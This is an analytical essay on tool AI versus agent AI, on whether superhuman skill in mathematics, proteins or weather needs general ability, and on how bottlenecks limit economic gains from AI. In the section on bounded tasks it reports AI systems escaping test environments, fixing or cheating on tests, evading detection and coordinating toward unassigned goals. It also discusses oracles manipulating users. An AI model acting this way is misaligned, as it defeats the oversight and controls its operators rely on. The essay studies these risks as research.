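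Bostrom discussed oracles and tools at length in *Superintelligence*. By Gwern's account, he accepted that an oracle is fairly easy to confine and that people can easily check some kinds of answers. But an oracle whose goal is to answer correctly might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or try to make the world simpler to predict. Even a perfectly safe oracle could help a malicious user. Tools may have no goals at all, but Bostrom worried that a program that searches for solutions may find dangerous ones its designers never considered, and that this becomes more likely as the search gets more powerful.

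The forum post *Tools want to become agents* gives an example. Suppose a company asks an AI tool how best to use its resources to achieve a goal. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at the job than anyone on the staff, so the best plan might be to put the tool in charge. The tool could recommend this without wanting power, and the recommendation might even be correct.

Bengio's design answers some of these objections better than Karnofsky's did. A system that only estimates probabilities doesn't have to pick a plan or present it persuasively. It can also estimate the chance of a particular harm when asked. But people still have to know which harms to ask about, so Yudkowsky's point applies to Scientist AI too, especially on subjects where it understands far more than its users.

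### Gwern's two arguments

Karnofsky's critics mostly argued that tools might be unsafe. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology, argued in 2016 that even safe tools would lose out to agents, both because agents are worth more money and because being an agent makes a system smarter.

The economic argument is first about speed. An overseer who approves every trade slows down a trading system, just as the human staff would slow down the drug company. The overseer may also start to make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

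People also usually want a result rather than advice about how to get it. Someone who asks for directions would generally prefer to be driven there. Gwern expects regulation and fear of disasters to slow the change, but thinks the pressure to remove people will always exist. Ngo made a similar prediction about the overseers of Drexler's services.

This argument depends on whether people can recover from the system's mistakes. A trader who loses money on one bad order can make it back on the next, but a hospital can't undo an operation. The argument also depends on how well people can judge the system's work. If a doctor still catches some of its serious errors, removing her saves time but harms patients. Chess programs became so strong that human help was worthless, but chess has fixed rules and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

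Gwern's learning argument, that a system learns more if it can choose what to look at, would apply even if people wanted AI only to answer questions. Suppose a bug entered a program in one of its last 1,024 versions, and testing a version shows whether the bug was there yet. A programmer can test the middle version, rule out the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which finds the faulty version in ten tests. If she had to choose all ten versions in advance, she would still have about 93 possible versions left.

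Gwern sees the same advantage at every level of AI. A network can select which parts of a sentence get the most computation. A training program can select the most useful examples or search for a better network design. A trained model can control how long it thinks, when it runs a calculation and what it looks up. Scientists who adjust an experiment as the results come in often learn more from the same number of trials. Gwern concludes that the best agent will be at least as intelligent as the best tool, and possibly much more so.

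Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it can do anything a tool can, and it does better when acting helps. The proof holds for an ideal agent, but real developers have to train one. He acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and he calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". A company with a limited budget might get a smarter system by putting its whole budget into training on prediction, which is how language models acquired most of their knowledge.

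Gwern also uses the word "action" broadly. Most of the actions on Gwern's list happen inside the computer and end when the calculation does. A translation network that concentrates on the important words in a sentence is making a choice in Gwern's sense, but it has no means of acting in the outside world, such as by booking a flight, and no reason to. A system that chooses training examples is only slightly more worrying. These examples show that a capable system needs to make choices, but not that it needs goals in the outside world.

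Bengio and his coauthors agree that choosing experiments is valuable, but deny that it requires an agent trained by rewards. A program could use Scientist AI to estimate how likely each possible result of an experiment is, calculate which experiment would rule out the most theories, and recommend that one to a scientist. It would choose using a formula that people can read. This approach could provide much of the benefit Gwern describes, but no one knows whether it would work as well as an agent that has learned from thousands of its own experiments.

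### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The economic argument has held up well. AI companies informally named 2025 "the year of the agent", according to Aguirre, and by late 2026 both OpenAI and Meta were offering personal agents to the public. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent in a month and a half. The figure doesn't show what people used the agent for, or whether they let it make important decisions. But it would be hard to argue now that customers only want advice.

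Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

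These users seem to have stopped approving every step, but they kept watching and stepped in when something looked wrong. This gives agents more freedom than Karnofsky's tools would have, but much less than an autonomous company would have. Programmers are unusual because they can test code quickly and go back to an earlier version if the agent breaks something. People may give agents less freedom in work where mistakes are permanent.

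The evidence on Gwern's learning argument comes mainly from research. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that methods improved on decades-old mathematical bounds by generating and scoring large numbers of candidates. A single answer from a model would rarely have been enough. The work on the Linux kernel and the Mythos model's discovery of software flaws also took many steps, as the systems looked through code, tried things and checked the results. In the protein experiments that Smith described, GPT-5 planned repeated rounds of tests for an automated laboratory. So the most impressive results have generally come from long runs with feedback.

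This supports Gwern's claim that choosing what to compute and test improves the results, but it doesn't show that the model itself has to be an agent. In a search for mathematical bounds, a fairly simple program can prompt a model for thousands of ideas, score them and keep the best ones. The model only suggests ideas and the program selects them, which is close to the arrangement LawZero recommends. These cases also don't compare an agent with an equally expensive model trained only to predict, so they can't show how much of the model's improvement came from acting during training and how much came from having more attempts and a reliable way to check them.

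The quality and cost of the feedback seem to matter a great deal. A computer can check a proof or a program quickly and cheaply, while a biological experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. Zitnik finds that laboratories have confirmed some hypotheses produced by AI systems, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "is still often anecdotal". *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British government research funder ARIA, likewise describes systems that run this cycle as early-stage. By Gwern's reasoning, choosing the right experiment should be most valuable when experiments are expensive. But AI has had the least chance to practice in those fields, so for now the learning advantage of agents is clearest where trial and error is cheap.

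### Bounded tasks and open-ended goals

A coding agent that spends six hours fixing a bug has agency, but somebody else chose the goal, and the job ends when the program passes its tests. An AI told to make as much money as possible would never finish. It would have to decide for itself what to do next, and it would nearly always benefit from more money, more computers and fewer people able to switch it off. Bengio and Yudkowsky mainly have this second kind in mind when they warn about agents.

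Nearly all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about tasks with an end point, such as mathematical searches, medical diagnosis and software repair. Personal agents are closer to autonomy because they can act without a new request each time, but their users can still change the instructions or disconnect their accounts. Nothing in the scientific results suggests that a system needs a permanent goal to become superhuman at a task, so defenders of tool AI have been largely right on this point.

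They have less reason to be confident that a bounded task keeps a system's behavior within bounds. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The goal was narrow, but a system that has learned to overcome obstacles may treat a restriction as another obstacle. Anthropic's models did something similar in their security exercises.

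Some later incidents are harder to explain as excessive effort on an assigned task. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped confinement to cheat and tried to avoid detection. Others "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyber attacks". The agents may have adopted these goals as steps toward their assigned tasks, so the incidents don't prove that they had lasting goals of their own. But they do show that giving an AI a limited task is not enough to control how it pursues that task.

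Scientist AI might avoid this problem, since its developers would never train it to overcome obstacles. But most commercial AI comes from models trained to complete tasks, and turning one into an agent takes little work. Programmers reportedly connected GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to a computer's command line within weeks of its release. The connecting program costs almost nothing compared with training the model.

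A superhuman tool could therefore come before AGI in OpenAI's sense, which requires autonomy, but it might remain only a tool until someone with access to the model decided to make it autonomous. That might take years if the owner kept the model private or the law restricted what it could do, or a few weeks if the developer published it for anyone to download.

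## Whether superhuman skill in one field needs general ability

Plans to keep AI as a tool assume that developers can make a system superhuman at medicine or physics without making it good at nearly everything else. So far, developers have produced superhuman AI either by building single-task systems such as AlphaGo or by training broad language models, which turned out to be far better than people at some tasks. The single-task systems show that superhuman skill doesn't always need general ability. But most of the striking results of 2026 came from broad models, so breadth may help more than the older examples suggest.

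### Specialists in games, proteins and weather

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. It had learned from strong players' games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules, and the same program learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind still had to train a separate network for each game, so the learning method was more general than any of the networks it produced.

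AlphaFold had a similar success in biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes a network that learned from the shapes biologists had already worked out. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes were not yet public, most of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

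A more recent case is GenCast, a weather forecasting model that Google DeepMind trained on four decades of weather records. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) compared it with the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast did better on 97% of 1,320 measures of accuracy and needed only about eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast. In February 2025, the European Centre began running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one.

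None of these systems needed to read, plan a project or know anything outside its field. But their developers had a huge supply of examples and could score every attempt automatically, because a Go game has a winner and the next day's weather shows whether a forecast was right. Few fields have both. A drug company has a limited number of past trials to learn from, and no program can reliably score a new business strategy.

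"Superhuman" also means something slightly different for weather. Nobody forecasts two weeks ahead by thought alone, so GenCast's real competitor was another computer program.

### How general models took over olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest of six very hard problems for high-school students. In July 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialized systems. AlphaProof had learned to write formal proofs with a method based on AlphaZero's, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). People first had to translate the problems into the language of the proof checker Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

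The specialist systems were well ahead of general models at that point. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. A year later, broad language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems, reaching the gold-medal standard while working in ordinary English and within the students' time limit. The mathematician Daniel Litt later told Epoch AI that basically every leading model had reached gold at the most recent olympiad.

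The specialist and general systems were never completely separate. AlphaProof relied on a version of Gemini, Google's general model, to turn many ordinary problems into formal ones it could practice on. In 2025, Google prepared Gemini with a collection of good solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematics problems. It said that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade, and that the solutions came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each solution but had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving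 them.

A much larger release in October gave a better idea of the failure rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, which is 6% of the problems it tried. It solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

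The 6% score was on problems that specialists had been unable to solve, in some cases for decades. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It implies that for many problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is about as hard as finding the perfect one. One example is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless there is a fast way to solve a huge class of problems that most researchers consider intractable.

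In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, but said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Her assessment makes it harder to dismiss AI's mathematics as rearranging familiar ideas, although the paper on another October proof, on the Riemann hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

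Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of *x*. The October proof set a weaker limit of roughly *x* to the power of 7/8. For *x* = 10<sup>16</sup>, ignoring smaller factors, this allows an error of about a hundred trillion, while the full hypothesis allows only about a hundred million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that even the weaker limit was a breakthrough and that human experts have since worked through the proof.

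The full proof came six weeks later, on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's Claude models and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running the whole proof through Lean again and then through a second, independently written checker. Neither found an error. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, Alpöge released no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

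An internal Anthropic model also refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026). The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the time needed grows essentially as *n*<sup>2</sup>, but the new method takes *n*<sup>1.9992</sup>. For a list of a million numbers, that saves only about 1% of the steps, but the result matters because researchers had used the assumption to argue that many other problems have no faster solution. The second assumption was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points takes essentially *n*<sup>3</sup> time, and the new method takes *n*<sup>2.9995</sup>.

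djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. People had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year. Frequent mentions are an imperfect sign of importance, but they don't depend on a company's choice of what to announce. AI wasn't just finding counterexamples, either. Among the top 300 problems, these made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

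It is less clear how broad the models behind these results are. The August solutions are the best evidence that a broad model can produce such results, because OpenAI was preparing to sell Astra as its main general model. Claude is also a broad model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the October results only to an "internal frontier model", which could be a general model or one with a lot of extra training in mathematics. Companies can provide this training fairly easily because a proof checker can score a model's attempts without a person. The results therefore support the claim that broad models can become superhuman at mathematics, but they don't show that a model gets there just by becoming broader.

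Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which outscored physicians on very difficult simulated cases, is a similar example from medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes a version in which a general language model plays a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other. OpenAI's o3 solved about 79% of the cases without the panel, compared with 85.5% for MAI-DxO at its most accurate, so most of the skill came from the general model. The physicians in these studies were generalists, so the scores don't show that the system would beat a specialist in the relevant disease.

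### Tasks where leading models still fall short

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and product design, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

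Progress has been fast, but the best model still fails on more than half of the projects, in the same month that a related model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Most people would score close to zero, because hardly any well-educated adult could both draw up plans for a building and animate a short film to a professional standard. The result therefore doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is less general than a person. The index better measures how far AI is from replacing a whole labor market of specialists, a much higher standard than AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

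Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which comes closer to measuring whether AI could do one person's job. Every model fell short of an employee's standard, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. When Epoch AI graded the work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. This could be a serious weakness in a long project, where somebody has to notice that an early result is poor and start again.

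*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests research judgment more directly by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with the paper's estimate of 77% for people. Someone flipping a coin would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test this long, so even the best model may have been guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near 50% and one scored below it.

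The test is small, and experts can be wrong about which research will turn out well. But it suggests that judgment about what to work on has not improved along with the ability to solve problems. Nobody has a quick way to score this judgment, which may be why training has improved it so little.

### How averaging decides the verdict

Whether a system this uneven is close to AGI depends partly on how its scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 57% for GPT-5 is an average across ten abilities, and its results on them differ widely. The table gives each model's score for each ability, as a share of the marks available.

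| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

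An ordinary average lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities depend on each other, so a system that can't store memories shouldn't get much credit for its general knowledge. He uses a family of averages called generalized means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

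Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score for one ability, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of abilities. The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. Lower values of *p* bring the result closer to the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 90%, so it looks almost like an AGI. The geometric mean of the same scores is 0%, because it is calculated by multiplying them together, so the system looks no better than one that can't do anything.

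Fourati averages the results for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 7%. He replaces zeros with one millionth because a single zero would otherwise reduce the result to zero whenever *p* is zero or negative.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean with the floor | Fourati's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
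| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0 | 90% | 0% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | under 1% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 16% | 24% |

The choice of floor greatly affects the geometric mean. If Fourati had chosen one billionth instead of one millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have dropped from 16% to 8%, although no test could detect the difference between those two levels of memory. He also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise the same. That change would raise the arithmetic mean by only three points but the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

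Neither average suits every purpose. Weakness in one necessary skill can make the drug company's project fail, so a measure that penalizes weaknesses is a better guide to whether one system could run it. A mathematician who wants a proof only cares whether the model can prove theorems, so including its hearing and visual skills in an average doesn't help her.

The scores also cannot measure superhuman ability, because they stop at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so even an advance large enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its AGI score. Both papers scored models that are now well out of date, and companies have had time to work on memory since then, but scores for newer models would have the same limit.

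### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure unevenness directly. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's own scores vary. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the model's results across tasks:

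$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the model's result on one task, *z̄* is its average result, and *N* is the number of tasks. A model that is equally good or equally bad at every task, compared with people, has an index of 0.

The paper works out the index for two tasks as an illustration. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, which gives a lower index of 0.91. It did better on both tasks, but the improvement was larger on visual puzzles, where the earlier model was weak. Two tasks are far too few to show that models in general are becoming more even, and the paper doesn't claim that they are. The human averages also come from different groups, and people who enter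 a mathematics competition are much better at mathematics than the average adult.

The paper suggests capping each score at, say, three standard deviations above average, so that one extreme score can't dominate the index. This hides the kind of unevenness that matters most here. Suppose a model is at the cap in mathematics and average at visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.5. Its successor is far better than any mathematician, but its mathematics score stays at the cap, while its puzzle score rises to one standard deviation above average. The index falls to 1.0, as if the model had become more even, although the gap between its two abilities has grown.

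Other evidence suggests that abilities do rise together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared many language models on standard tests and found that one common factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others, much as people who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the rest.

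This is good evidence against treating a language model as a set of unrelated skills. Companies improve most skills at once when they train a bigger model on more data. But a common factor describes differences between models, and a single model can still be much better at some skills than others. If three models scored 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics and 20, 30 and 40 in memory, the two abilities would be perfectly correlated, yet every model would score 60 points lower in memory than in mathematics.

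Standard tests also leave out much of what real work requires. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks but 17 points apart on Epoch's real work. What the benchmarks measure in common was not enough to predict which model would do that work better.

### The case for specialization

Some researchers think developers should stop aiming for generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that even people aren't general. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, and they overlook what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but it isn't very hard to write a program that beats him, so the paper concludes that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than other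 people.

Demis Hassabis argues that the human brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They argue that limited resources favor specialists. A system that uses all its computing power on one task should beat one that spreads the same amount over many. Training on several tasks can also make a network worse at some of them, if the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters. AlphaFold is their main example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would be as good at either as a specialist.

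They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method is better than the others when averaged over every possible problem. But nearly all of those problems have no pattern to learn, and nobody would want to solve them. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, so one system could still be the best at many of them. Proteins and laundry have little in common, but number theory and programming share much more, especially now that writing a formal proof is a kind of programming.

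Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system might match a specialist if it specialized internally, for example by sending different requests to different parts of its network. This makes their claim hard to test, because they could attribute any broad model's success to internal specialization. Ngo and Drexler disagreed about the same issue when they debated whether the parts of a single network count as separate services.

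The paper also warns that small errors add up when a language model produces a long answer one piece at a time, though this argument has held up less well. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is about 37%, and through 1,000 steps about 0.004%. But errors don't have to accumulate if a proof checker can reject a bad step and let the model try again. This is how a language model could contribute to a proof 17 million lines long. The warning may still apply to work that isn't checked along the way, such as the open-ended research in Epoch AI's test.

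Instead of AGI, they propose aiming for superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to beat people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This is a strange goal for critics of generality, since a system that could quickly learn to beat people at anything would be more versatile than AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it. As in Drexler's model, the process that creates the specialists would be broad, even if each specialist were narrow.

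### How much breadth the best results required

Nobody has trained a mathematics-only model with the budget of a leading general model and compared the two. General models now produce the most impressive proofs, which could be simply because AI companies make money from them and so give them most of their computing power. A specialized model with the same resources might do just as well. Specialized models are still the natural choice for predicting weather and protein shapes, where the data are mostly numbers and measurements, and a language model can run them to get a forecast or a structure.

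Even so, breadth probably did help with the mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to a Quanta article that Torres summarizes. A system that has read all of that work can connect results that no single person knows. It also has to understand ordinary mathematical writing, which uses explanations and analogies and omits steps that readers are expected to fill in. Language models can read problems as written, whereas AlphaProof needed people to translate its olympiad problems into a formal language in 2024.

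This is a good deal of breadth, but much less than AGI requires. The proof depended on keeping a project going for months, though not on recognizing speech or understanding a film. Alpöge did much to keep the project going. He had Claude start with an easier kind of mathematics, then steered it toward an area where he thought two ideas might combine. Claude supplied a crucial idea near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Most of OpenAI's October results took only a few hours each, so the model could find them without a person to keep the work going.

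The evidence therefore favors the view that superhuman results can come before AGI, but it gives less support to the idea that they will come from narrow systems. Narrow systems produced the superhuman results on proteins and weather, but the results in mathematics, and to a large extent in diagnosis, came from models that can also write software, draft contracts and hold a conversation. A company that tries to build a model with superhuman skill in mathematics this way will also give it many other abilities, including some the company may not want.

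## How far strength in a few fields can change the world

By late 2026 AI was superhuman at proving theorems and at finding flaws in software, while people still did most other work. Some kinds of change require broader ability than others. Much faster economic growth requires AI that can do a very wide range of work. Faster science requires broad ability in some fields and very little breadth in others. Strategic power, meaning the ability to harm or coerce others, may need only one superhuman skill and an organization that knows how to use it.

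### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI does a share *f* of a job *k* times faster than people did, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 to show how little a computer gains when engineers speed up only part of its work. It is now known as Amdahl's law.

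| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 1.4 times | about 1.4 times |
| 90% | about 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | about 91 times | 100 times |

If AI does 30% of the work in a job, making it a million times faster than people instead of a thousand has almost no effect on how long the job takes. Increasing AI's share of the work from 30% to 90% cuts that time to about a seventh.

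The formula assumes that the job has fixed steps, that every step is necessary, and that the people AI replaces don't help with the remaining steps. It also requires a value for *f*, which nobody really knows. *AI's most important number has never been measured* (2026) points out that every published estimate of how much knowledge work must stay human comes from studies of how people spend their time now, not of how little human time the work needs. A lawyer may spend a third of her week in meetings, but some of those meetings might become unnecessary once AI can write a new draft in seconds.

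The result changes a great deal if the replaced workers can help elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that can move its budget between tasks. In his main example, machines already do half of the research tasks and account for a third of the spending. Suppose AI then takes over 90% of what the human researchers do, and all the machines become infinitely productive. If the laboratory kept dividing its budget as before, progress would be 15 times faster. If it instead spent everything on the few tasks that still need people, the effort on each would also rise 15 times, and progress could be up to 225 times faster.

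Benjamin Jones calculates that a tenfold acceleration, his standard for transformative AI, requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. If AI took over only a quarter of the researchers' tasks, the acceleration would be at most fourfold, even with infinitely productive machines.

Even these limits are optimistic for many kinds of research, because they rest on the assumptions that microscopes and particle accelerators are also infinitely productive and that more money always speeds up the remaining work. For example, a drug company that triples its staff still has to wait five years to measure patients' five-year survival.

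### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies and call the slow parts weak links. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

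A weak link matters less if people can do without it. If film-making software became free, a studio might replace some location shoots with computer graphics, but it would still need electricity. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which people shift from one input to another when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. A value of 0 means they can't substitute at all.

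Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use it to calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at one part of the economy while the output of everything else stayed the same:

$$\frac{\text{new GDP}}{\text{old GDP}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here *s* is the share of GDP currently spent on the work that gets automated. Software is about 2% of GDP, and they assume cognitive work is a third.

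| Elasticity of substitution, σ | GDP gain from infinitely productive software | GDP gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1% | about 19% |
| 0.5 | about 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | about 6% | about 240% |

When σ is 0.5, the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI. When σ reaches 1, the gain has no limit, because people can always replace the scarce inputs with more of the free one.

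Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, partly because of evidence from computing. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50 million times since the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other things, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it. Instead, the share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. Other estimates are higher, such as the 0.7 that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI cite for substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

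The 19% figure is also probably too low, because the calculation leaves out what the office workers, who earn a third of GDP, would do next. If they moved into nursing, construction or repairs, those parts of the economy would grow too. The calculation is most useful for showing that even infinite ability at a third of the economy's work need not produce infinite growth.

There is some historical evidence that breadth matters. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, American businesses would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth. The estimate depends heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's judgment of which tasks machines had taken over and when. But even with a much lower σ, more than half of the growth would have been lost.

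They calculate that if 5% of tasks always need people, infinite productivity at the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060 in their faster scenario. AI would meet most definitions of AGI well before it could do every task in the economy, so the most extreme growth probably can't come before AGI.

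Economists and AI researchers both expect rapid growth once AI has replaced people at nearly everything, but they disagree sharply about the timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects automation sooner.

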